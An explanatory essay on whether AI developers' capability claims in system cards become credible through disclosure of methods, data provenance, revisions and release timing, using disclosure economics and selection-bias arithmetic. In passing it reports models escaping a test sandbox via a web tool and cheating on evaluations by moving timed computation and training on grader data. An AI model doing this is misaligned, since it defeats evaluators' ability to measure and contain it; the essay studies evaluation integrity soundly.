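# Can AI developers make their own capability estimates credible by disclosing methods, data sources, revisions and release dates?

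## What do AI developers publish about their own capability tests, and why is it doubted?

Companies that build large AI models also run most of the tests of what those models can do. They publish the results with each new model, usually in a document called a system card or model card, and customers, investors and regulators use the figures in it. An evaluation is a test of an AI model under stated conditions, scored by a stated rule. A benchmark is a set of test items that many developers use, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions that even specialists find difficult. The developer uses evaluations and other evidence to infer a capability estimate, which is a claim about what the model can do. For example, a developer might estimate that a model can do a specialist's work partly because it answered 65% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but whether that estimate is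 right depends on much more than the test result.

People doubt developers' estimates of their own models' capabilities because the developers choose the tests, run them, decide which results to publish, and stand to gain or lose by the outcome. Everyone else sees the finished document, and NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that details of how developers reached their results can be scant. Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and developers already disclose some information.

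### From model cards to system cards

The practice began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- to two-page record of who built it, what it is for, which data and metrics were used to evaluate it, and how results differ between groups of people, for example by age or skin type. Their two examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, and their main worry was biased performance discovered only after deployment, not exaggerated ability. Still, they wanted the card to name the developer partly so that readers could infer conflicts of interest, and they allowed companies to keep proprietary training techniques private. They also accepted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, a point that *A framework for fostering transparency in shared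 artificial intelligence models* (2021) highlights.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that outsiders are often ill-equipped to assess what developers say about themselves, so developers should make falsifiable claims that people can check using evidence and arguments. One of their ten recommendations was to work towards third-party auditing as an alternative to self-assessment. Developers' disclosure documents then multiplied without settling into a common form. The US telecommunications agency NTIA compared several in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta had broken down LLaMA's training data by source but described LLaMA 2's only as a new mix of public data, and OpenAI had declined to give even the size of GPT-4. NTIA concluded that such differences make it hard to tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not know it. The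 documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's June 2026 card for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads each card as it comes out, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he had skipped parts of it.

### One score from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, is about 210 pages long and dated 1 September 2026. Version 5.2 followed in November. The card contains enough detail to trace how a single figure was produced. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them.

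Anthropic first had to decide which tests to run and which to report. The card lists the tests it reported and sometimes explains why others are missing. For example, Anthropic skipped a set of automated AI research tasks because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them. Readers can dispute that reason. But if a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and doesn't mention it, readers have no way of knowing that the test took place.

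A capability score also depends on which version of the model is tested. Developers save snapshots of a model at various points in training, and they may keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, but Fable 5.1 has the stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic states which version each section of its report covers. Otherwise, "the model's score" could mean either number.

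The next decisions concern elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power or extra training. Much of this depends on the scaffold, or harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. For the version of Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic's scaffold let the model search the web, open pages and run code, with a cap of one million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Testers also restricted the page-opening tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because an earlier model had found a way to use free-form addresses to run its own code outside the test environment. Tools added 4.1 points on this exam, more than the 1.2 points separating Fable 5.1 from Fable 5 in the same row of results. On Chartography, a test of reading specialist charts,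 tools raised Fable 5.1's score from 42.6% to 86.2%.

Models do not give the same answer every time, so the number of runs matters too. Anthropic usually averages five trials, but on Terminal-Bench it ran each task ten or fifteen times and reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. It also gives readers an unusually good comparison by listing its own score for an older model, Claude Opus 5 (52.3%), beside the score on the benchmark's public leaderboard (51.8%).

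After running a test, a developer has to decide which results count. A model with web access may find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another of its models review every transcript, and marked confirmed cases of copying as wrong. Suppose a model gets 1,625 of the 2,500 questions right, 50 of them by copying. Its score is 65.0% if the copied answers count, 64.3% if those 50 questions are dropped, and 63.0% if they are marked wrong. All three scores are defensible, provided the reader knows which one is reported. Developers also have to decide how to handle faulty test items. For ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software, Anthropic excluded 34 of 200 tasks because the original programs themselves failed too many of the hidden tests. For a legal benchmark, it excluded 16 of 1,251 problems and says it had identified them before testing. The timing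 matters because a tester who picks exclusions after seeing the scores can influence the result.

Scoring often involves judgment. Another Claude model graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. For DRACO, a benchmark of open-ended research questions, Anthropic cites the benchmark's own finding that changing the grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, though the ranking of the systems stays the same.

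Most of the judgement comes in interpreting the results. A capability index is one way to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI, for example, built one from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch also has a general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the AECI, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00.

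A developer may also make a rule-out claim, which asserts that a model lacks a capability or stays below a threshold. In biology, for example, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which marks a model that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. A reader could not have reached that conclusion from the automated scores alone. In one exercise, which asks for predictions about RNA sequences, Mythos 5.1 beat the 90th-percentile human participant. Anthropic treats such results as necessary but insufficient signs of danger, and it bases its conclusion largely on the judgement of expert reviewers, who found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

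That may well be a fair reading of the evidence, but a reader cannot tell which results would have led to the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), while agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion on biology. In the same post, Mowshowitz also disputes another rule-out claim. Anthropic had a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its own AI research, and it judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short. The central estimate that Mowshowitz quotes was 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation gave 2 or more. These results do not support a confident claim that the figure is below 2. The day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

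*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, proposes checking what a developer claims, what it actually tested, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a science benchmark that developers use to support broad statements about "reasoning". Even if the scores are sound, they may not support claims that broad.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. It publishes a card alongside each model, after the testing is done, so readers learn about its testing choices and its conclusions at the same time.

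### Why a developer might shade the result

High scores attract customers and investors. When Fable 5.2 came out, the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* covered its results alongside Anthropic's upcoming stock market debut. The model scored 69.9% on a long-form programming benchmark, compared with 65.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

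Developers have the opposite incentive for dangerous capabilities, because a high score leads to restrictions on the model. Anthropic at first gave only a handful of organisations access to a Mythos-level model, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and released a public version less than three months later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safeguards also make a model less useful. Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research and passes blocked requests to older models, and organisations that need more must apply for access to Mythos, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A company that rated its model slightly less capable could avoid some of these restrictions.

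None of that proves that any developer has distorted a result. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1's help with biology more tightly than that of weaker models even though it had ruled out CB-2, which suggests that it was not doing everything it could to avoid safeguards. The incentives also don't divide neatly by subject, because the same skill can be both a selling point and a cause for concern. In a test described by Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, an ability that appeals to security teams but worries other people. Warnings about a model's dangers can also serve as advertising. Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic had overhyped the cyber abilities of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found a major advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack.

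Leaving out the same detail can mislead readers in either direction. For example, *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a blog post, explains that some scores count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer selling the model could report 89% without mentioning the ten attempts, and customers would expect far too much of a single attempt. A developer keen to rule out a danger could report 20% without mentioning that it allowed only one attempt, although an attacker can make many. Readers who notice that a detail is missing therefore cannot correct for it unless they also know whether the developer wanted a high or low score.

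In Anthropic's biology tests, expert reviewers generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of the model so that refusals would not lower the results. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found were somewhat more pronounced in that version than in the finished model, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence. Without that disclosure, its rule-out claim would have looked firmer than the evidence allowed.

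### Four kinds of disclosure

Developers can publish their methods to address the suspicion that favourable settings produced the score. These methods include the choices described above, from model version to grading, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Even complete methods don't show whether the test items or answers were in the model's training data. If they were (contamination), a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Readers therefore also need to know the data's provenance, meaning who made the test items, who paid for them, and which people and systems have had access to them. Mythos 5.1 scored 93.88% with tools on 49 mathematics problems drawn from research abstracts of June 2026, but its training data also run to June 2026, and Anthropic says that it cannot rule out some contamination. For the RNA exercise, by contrast, Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics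 supplied unpublished sequences.

A revision log is a dated list of what changed in a published result or method, why, and with what effect. It addresses the worry that a developer might quietly alter a figure or description people have already relied on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a very simple one. Six days after publication, the company corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. The entry records the change and the date, but not the reason or the effect on the score.

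A release schedule sets dates or triggers for publication before the results are known, so that a developer cannot wait for a good result or withhold a bad one. Anthropic's rule of one card per model release is such a trigger, but it does not cover everything the company announces. In its launch post for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a model trained by Mythos 5 outperformed a recent model published in *Science* that was a hundred times larger, and that it intended to publish the results "in the coming months". Customers could read the claim that day, but they had no evidence to examine and no firm date for its publication.

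Disclosing methods, data sources, revisions and release dates can make a claim more transparent, meaning that readers can see how the developer arrived at it. A claim is checkable if someone outside the company could discover that it is wrong, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues meant by verifiable. Neither property makes a claim true. For six days, the Opus 4.8 card openly listed a token limit that did not exist, and probably nobody outside Anthropic could have caught the mistake. The AECI figure for Mythos 5.1 comes with a careful interval, but outsiders cannot recompute it without the internal benchmarks. Anthropic is even less open about its measures of how far AI speeds up its own research, many of which it redacted from the public version of its risk report, though its conclusion from them may still be correct. The Terminal-Bench score for Opus 5 is easier to check than any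 of these, because anyone can look up the leaderboard and see that its figure is within half a point of the reported score.

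## When does disclosure by an interested party make a claim believable?

Economists have studied this question mostly by looking at sellers, who usually know more about a product than buyers do and profit when buyers think well of it. A developer with a new AI model is in the same position. In two papers from 1981, economists concluded that under certain conditions a self-interested seller will reveal everything, even without competitors or a law that requires it. AI developers meet some of these conditions but not others.

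### Why silence can give a seller away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may reveal as much or as little as they like, but cannot lie. If the seller says only that the box contains at least six, a buyer can work out that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

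The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose model quality ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each developer knows its own model's quality and can prove it. Readers might begin by assuming that silent developers' models are average, at 0.5. Any developer with a better model then gains by publishing, which leaves only models below 0.5 in the silent group, with an average of 0.25. Once readers notice, they lower their estimate to 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 publish too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible model has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

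Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result without going through the steps one at a time. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report each one precisely, report it vaguely or leave it out, as long as every report is true. Since he can always reveal everything, he will never settle for a valuation below the one the full data would justify. Buyers who understand salesmen's motives are right on average, so if no salesman gets less than the data justify, none can get more, and they gain nothing by being vague.

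Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. But his proof and Milgrom's both depend heavily on their assumptions. Sellers must tell the truth, which is plausible if buyers can check after the sale what they were told. Disclosure must be free. Buyers must know that the seller has the information and which way the seller wants to influence them. Milgrom also supposes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and admits that this assumption is extreme.

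Disclosure carries risks for AI developers. If they publish test questions, the questions can leak into the training data of later models, and the details of a biology test might help someone misuse a model. Grossman warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and even a modest cost leaves some results hidden. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. A developer at 0.2 who publishes is left with 0.1. If everyone below 0.2 stays silent, readers value the silent group at its average, also 0.1, so nobody below 0.2 has a reason to publish.

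A developer's interest is also less obvious than an apple seller's. The seller always wants buyers to think the box holds more apples, but a developer may want customers to see a high cybersecurity score and regulators to see a low one. Readers therefore can't tell whether an undisclosed score is high or low.

### When readers don't know whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as annual earnings forecasts, which would move the firm's share price without changing its later earnings. Unravelling implies that they should publish. But investors may not know whether a manager has a forecast, and then they can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has none.

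A small change to the earlier example shows how much this matters. Quality is still equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, but the developer now has a test result only with probability p. Developers without a result have to stay silent, and the average quality of their models is 0.5. Developers with a result publish it if it exceeds x, the value that readers place on silence, and otherwise hide it. The silent developers are therefore a mixture: a share 1 − p of all developers have no result, and a share px have a bad one, with an average quality of x/2. Readers value silence correctly when x equals the average quality of the mixture:

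x = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

Rearranging gives px²/2 + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0, so x is about 0.24 when p is 0.9 and about 0.41 when p is 0.5. Developers withhold results below those values however carefully readers reason, because the silent group always includes some developers with no result to disclose, and they raise its average.

Developers that hide low results also reduce the value readers put on untested models. When p is 0.9, about 32% of developers are silent, and roughly two-thirds of those are hiding a result. Readers value a model with a hidden result of 0.05 at 0.24, but they give the same value to an untested model whose expected quality is 0.5. The developer of the untested model would like to prove that it has no result, but it is hard to prove that a test never took place.

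A developer has more reason to publish a result if readers might learn that it exists, even if they can't see it. Dye found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether they have received information. In the example with p at 0.5, suppose readers have an even chance of finding out whether the developer ran the test. A developer that hides a result might then be recognized as hiding it, so the threshold for publishing drops from 0.41 to 0.28.

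Dye also found that the firm's expected selling price at first falls as investors become more likely to be informed, and rises only once that likelihood is already high. This happens because bidders in an auction protect themselves against overpaying, so it may not carry over to AI. If it does, a developer could have a reason to resist small steps towards openness even though it would gain from large ones.

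The value of p varies greatly between AI tests. When a developer leaves out a popular benchmark that it reported for its previous model, readers can be almost certain that it has a result or could easily have got one. With p at 0.99, readers value silence at only 0.09. But few people outside the company may know that an internal test exists, so the developer can leave out a bad result and readers will hardly mark the model down for it.

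In the example above, chance decides who has a result. But a developer that fears what a test would show can choose not to run it, and then truthfully report that it has no evidence of a problem. It therefore helps that Anthropic explained its decision to skip a set of AI research tasks, because readers learn that the result is missing because nobody ran the test.

### Picking the best of ten results

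A developer usually has many results rather than one, and publishes the best. Milgrom analysed a salesman who has N pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only k of them. The salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. By this logic, if a developer ran 40 comparable tests and listed five in its launch post, readers should assume that the other 35 went no better than the weakest of the five. But readers can do this only if they know how many tests the developer ran.

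Random error makes the problem worse, because the best result is then partly due to luck. Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one on a fresh sample of 100 questions. A single score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will average about 57.7%, nearly 8 points too high. About one time in four, at least one variant will reach 60%. The published score comes from a real test, but repeating that test with new questions would probably give a score of around 50%.

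The table shows how the error grows with the number of variants, and how much the best score varies between such exercises compared with the variants' average score.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score (points) | Standard deviation of the best score (points) | Standard deviation of the average score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
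| 10 | 7.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

A reader who knows that there were ten variants can subtract 7.7 points and be right on average, but one who thinks there was only one will take 57.7% as the model's true score. Private testing of several variants on a public leaderboard creates the same difficulty. In practice, subtracting 7.7 points would usually be too much, because variants usually differ in ability and the winner then owes part of its lead to being better. It would also be too much if the variants all answered the same 100 questions, because their scores would then tend to rise and fall together. A developer can state the number of variants and whether they shared questions in one sentence, and without that information readers can't make even a rough correction.

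Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, found that a selected result is often more informative to a reader than a randomly chosen one. In the table, the best of ten scores has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 5 for a single score, so a reader who subtracts 7.7 points from the best score gets a more accurate estimate than one random test would give. The average of all ten would be more accurate still. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teaching posts, in which candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. The examiners know that every candidate had this choice, so they can allow for it when they mark.

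The advantage of selecting the best score depends on the shape of the random error. Normal errors have a thin upper tail, so the highest scores bunch together. Exponential errors have a thicker one, and the best of ten draws varies about 24% more than a single draw, which makes selection harmful. The Gumbel distribution lies between them, and taking the best of k draws from it raises the result by a constant, log k, without changing its spread. Percentage scores on a long list of independent questions are close to normal. I am less sure that selection helps on tests where a rare fluke can transform the result, such as when a model with web access stumbles on the answers, because the best of many runs is then quite likely to be the fluke.

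How the developer chooses which run to report also matters. Suppose it reruns a test until a score clears a bar, such as 55%, and reports that run. If the errors are normally distributed, Di Tillio and colleagues' results imply that the reported score is less informative than a single random run, and becomes less so as the bar rises. Readers of the finished system card would find it hard to tell whether the developer did this or reported the best of a fixed number of runs.

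All of these corrections require readers to know how much selection took place. Di Tillio and colleagues find that slight uncertainty about the number of attempts does no great harm, but that more uncertainty tends to hurt the reader. A reader who thinks one variant and ten are equally likely, and so subtracts half of the 7.7 points, will be off by almost 4 points on average whichever is true. Readers who don't suspect selection can do worse, because as the number of attempts grows, they end up accepting the claim whether or not it is true. However, an unsuspecting reader who leaned towards rejecting the claim can gain from mild selection, because the good claims it leads them to accept outweigh the bad ones.

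### How sceptical people are in practice

Unravelling also requires readers to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. The receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggest that many of them were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

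In the earlier example, if every developer has a result and readers value models with undisclosed results at 0.5, those models are worth 0.25 on average. If readers think one step further and value them at 0.25, the models whose results are still undisclosed are worth 0.125 on average. Readers who stop at any step before the end value models with undisclosed results at twice their true average.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* found a similar imbalance in an experiment on strategic sample selection. Participants playing researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and they behaved much as the theory predicts. Participants evaluating the research departed significantly from the predictions, although they mostly responded in the right direction when conditions changed. Those playing researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

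Regulators and large customers can hire specialists, so they may be better than participants in laboratory experiments at judging what a developer has left out. But they also get little feedback. Readers learn to distrust omissions by finding out what was omitted, and results that a developer decides not to publish usually stay unpublished.

### Four conditions for believing a developer

These arguments and experiments suggest that a developer's disclosure deserves belief when readers can check its content, know all the tests behind it, and know that the developer committed itself before seeing the results, and when a false statement would harm the developer. AI evaluation meets some of these conditions better than others.

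Some of what developers publish is easy to check, such as a score that also appears on a public leaderboard, but broad claims are harder. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify because nobody has said what "best" means. A claim that a model is better at "reasoning" can't be verified for the same reason.

Rule-out claims are harder to support through disclosure. A developer can prove that a model is able to solve a problem by publishing the solution, but it can't prove inability in the same way, because better prompts, more computing power or extra training might have succeeded where its testers failed. With Grossman's box of apples, a seller can show that there are at least six by taking out six, but has to let the buyer search the whole box to show that there are at most six. Unravelling works when a developer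 wants to prove high capability, but honest and complete disclosure of a low result may still leave readers unconvinced, and they would be right to want evidence of how hard the testers tried.

Developers rarely list every test they ran. The number of trials behind a published score does not show which tests, model snapshots or prompts the company tried and dropped. A complete list could leave out some results, because readers who knew only that a test had taken place could still ask about it. Dye's work suggests that this knowledge alone would lead developers to hide less.

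A longer disclosure is not necessarily more useful. For the ten variants, the useful disclosure was a single number. Grossman worried that broad legal duties to disclose, such as those in securities law, lead sellers to publish enormous amounts of material to protect themselves from lawsuits, which makes it hard for buyers to find what matters. A 319-page system card could have the same effect, whatever the reason for its length.

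It is even less common for developers to commit to a plan before seeing the results. Anthropic says that it chose its exclusions from a legal benchmark before testing, but readers have only its word for the timing. Preregistration, in which a tester records the plan before seeing any results, would give them better evidence. A plan can't cover everything, because testers learn as they go, and Anthropic would have been foolish to leave the loophole in its web tool open just to follow a plan. Readers need a dated record of such changes, made before anyone knows whether they raise or lower the score.

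Honest developers also have reason to want disclosure. Suppose readers come to expect that everyone tests ten variants and publishes the best. If a developer tests only one and scores 50%, readers will mark it down to about 42%, so it has to test ten to keep up. The 2018 working version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen) describes this as a pure rat race when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution and readers fully anticipate the selection. The extra tests change nobody's conclusions and the developer pays for them, so it would be better off if it could commit to not running them, or to disclosing them.

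A claim is also more believable if the seller would lose money by making it falsely. Grossman's diamond seller guarantees the stone's weight in writing and takes it back if an independent party finds that it weighs less. If quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty on an outcome that both sides will be able to observe. Suppose an AI agent's finished job is worth $10,000 to a customer and a failed one is worth $2,000. A full warranty would pay the customer $8,000 for each failure. A developer whose agent fails 10% of the time would expect to pay $800 per job, and one whose agent fails 40% of the time would expect to pay $3,200. The customer would no longer need to believe either developer's benchmark scores. Grossman showed that under these conditions buyers should treat anything less than a full warranty as a sign of poor quality, and he was surprised that sellers did not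 offer warranties more often.

AI developers would have good reasons to hesitate before offering a warranty. Grossman assumed that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, whereas an agent's success depends partly on the customer's instructions. A warranty also adds little credibility to claims that rule out dangerous capabilities, because the people harmed if a model is more dangerous than its developer said may not be customers. Developers still risk their reputations when they publish a false result, but the size of that risk depends on how likely they are to be caught. If a false claim is worth $10 million to a company and outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing it, the loss on exposure has to exceed $200 million before the company should expect to lose money by lying, compared with $20 million if the chance of exposure is 50%.

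## What must be disclosed about how a test was run, and how much do developers disclose?

Outsiders are more likely to catch a wrong score if they can repeat the test, or at least estimate what the score would have been under other conditions. To do either, they need about a dozen details of how the developer ran the test. Most take a sentence or two to report, and each helps prevent a different mistake.

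### The model and its safeguards

A reader needs to know which version of a model the developer tested and who hosted it, because the same model can perform differently on different companies' computers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, warns that hosts may limit how much text a model can take in or store its parameters less precisely.

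Even a developer can make mistakes in how it tests its own models. While testing Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of text even if they could handle a million. It re-ran the tests for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, published the updated scores and said they did not affect its earlier conclusions. Anyone trying to reproduce the original scores with the full million tokens might have got different results without knowing why.

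Readers also need to know whether safeguards were active during the test, because a model that refuses a task can appear unable to do it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes those models look less dangerous than they would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Customers, on the other hand, can overestimate what a product will do if the developer tests a model without safeguards and then sells a version that refuses some of the same tasks.

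### Prompts, scaffolds and budgets

Testers usually try several prompts, because the wording can raise or lower a score. If they choose the best prompt using the same questions that produce the reported score, part of the improvement will be luck, just as the highest score among ten equally good models overstates that model's ability. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning the prompts on 70–80% of the test, and reporting only the score on the remaining 20–30%, which the testers have not yet looked at.

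Following that advice makes the reported score less precise. On a 100-question test, it leaves about 25 questions for the score, and if a model gets half of them right, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. NAAIMES accepts that the best split depends on the size of the test. Readers therefore need to know how the testers arrived at the prompt as well as the prompt's wording.

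The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on an AI chip. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of human work, and a 300-fold speedup as 40 hours. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just under the eight-hour threshold, and 427-fold with an experimental one, far above the 40-hour threshold.

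The scaffold also changed how Opus 4.6 ranked against other models. With the standard scaffold, it did worse than the older Opus 4.5 (252-fold) and less than half as well as Mythos Preview (399-fold). With the experimental scaffold, it beat both. The table gives no results for the other two models with the experimental scaffold, so readers can't tell which of the three would do best if they all used it. These figures are the best of several trials, so luck may account for some of the differences. Anthropic did not use them in its decision about the model's risks.

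Different testers can also get very different results from the same model. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and it scored 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the previous version of Sonnet. The evaluation group METR had earlier got 0.51 from that previous version, so the two testers' scores for the same model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models.

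Time and token budgets affect scores in a similar way. Outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. They had severely limited its time, so Anthropic describes the result as a lower bound. Without knowing about the time limit, readers might have concluded that the fifth insight was beyond the model. When a run has a large budget, readers can overestimate the performance an ordinary customer will get with a much smaller one.

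A full description of how a test was run can be short. In Anthropic's RNA exercise, each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, a million tokens and eight attempts. The 57 people who did the same exercise were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. A reader can conclude from these details that the comparison with people was reasonably fair.

The number of attempts matters most when a developer counts only the model's best one. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, where its model had one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

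An average over several attempts can also hide important differences. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 out of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving each task every time it tries. Both average 70%. After five runs, the first agent has solved the same 70 tasks every time, while the second has solved nearly all 100 at least once but only about 17 all five times. A company that can check the answers and pick the best would prefer the second agent, and one that wants to leave an agent unsupervised would prefer the first.

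Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that developers report how much the results for each task vary between runs, so that readers can tell consistent agents from inconsistent ones. The Princeton team tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Agents often coped well with real technical faults but failed when someone reworded the same request.

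### Scoring, exclusions and uncertainty

In spring 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

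*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, which would have hidden the improvement. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But few readers would have guessed that the choice of format could determine whether the results showed no progress or a nine-point gain.

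Testers sometimes have good reason to exclude a trial. In Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that the company had not seen in those tests before. On one task, it moved the calculations outside the part of the program that the test was timing. On another, it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded every trial its checks had flagged, and people reviewed all the top-scoring trials. But Anthropic did not say in its note about the exclusions how many trials it dropped, so readers can't tell how common the cheating was.

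Testers can find such cases only by reading the transcripts. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how CAISI built AI tools to search for cheating in its own tests. NAAIMES asks testers to keep full logs and to label each run as debugging, development or final. An inspector could use those logs to count how many settings the testers had tried and dropped. Readers need this number when a developer may have picked its best result.

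A score also needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from ISED, the government department that houses Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

Developers also have to say what the margin covers. Suppose the model in the Canadian example gives the same answers every time. Five runs would all score 83%, and the developer could truthfully report that the results did not vary. But a new set of 100 similar questions might easily give 78% or 88%. Repeating the test on the same questions measures how consistent the model is, while the confidence interval estimates how well it would do on similar questions. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing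 benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance in this way, or fail to measure the uncertainty accurately.

The developer's choice of analysis can matter even more. To find out whether its models had begun to improve faster, Anthropic compared the recent growth of its capability index with the earlier growth. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models marked the turning point. Anthropic published the whole range. If it had published only one result, readers could not have known how much it depended on the choice of turning point.

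### From a score to a conclusion

Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on a set of virology questions that include images, while experts who took the same test averaged 22.1%. Without this human baseline, readers would probably underestimate the model, because 57.4% would be a mediocre mark in most exams.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry results only with those of other Gemini models and gave no human baseline. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. One of these comparisons makes the model look better than it should, because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. For a baseline to be useful, developers therefore have to report who the people were and which version of the test they took.

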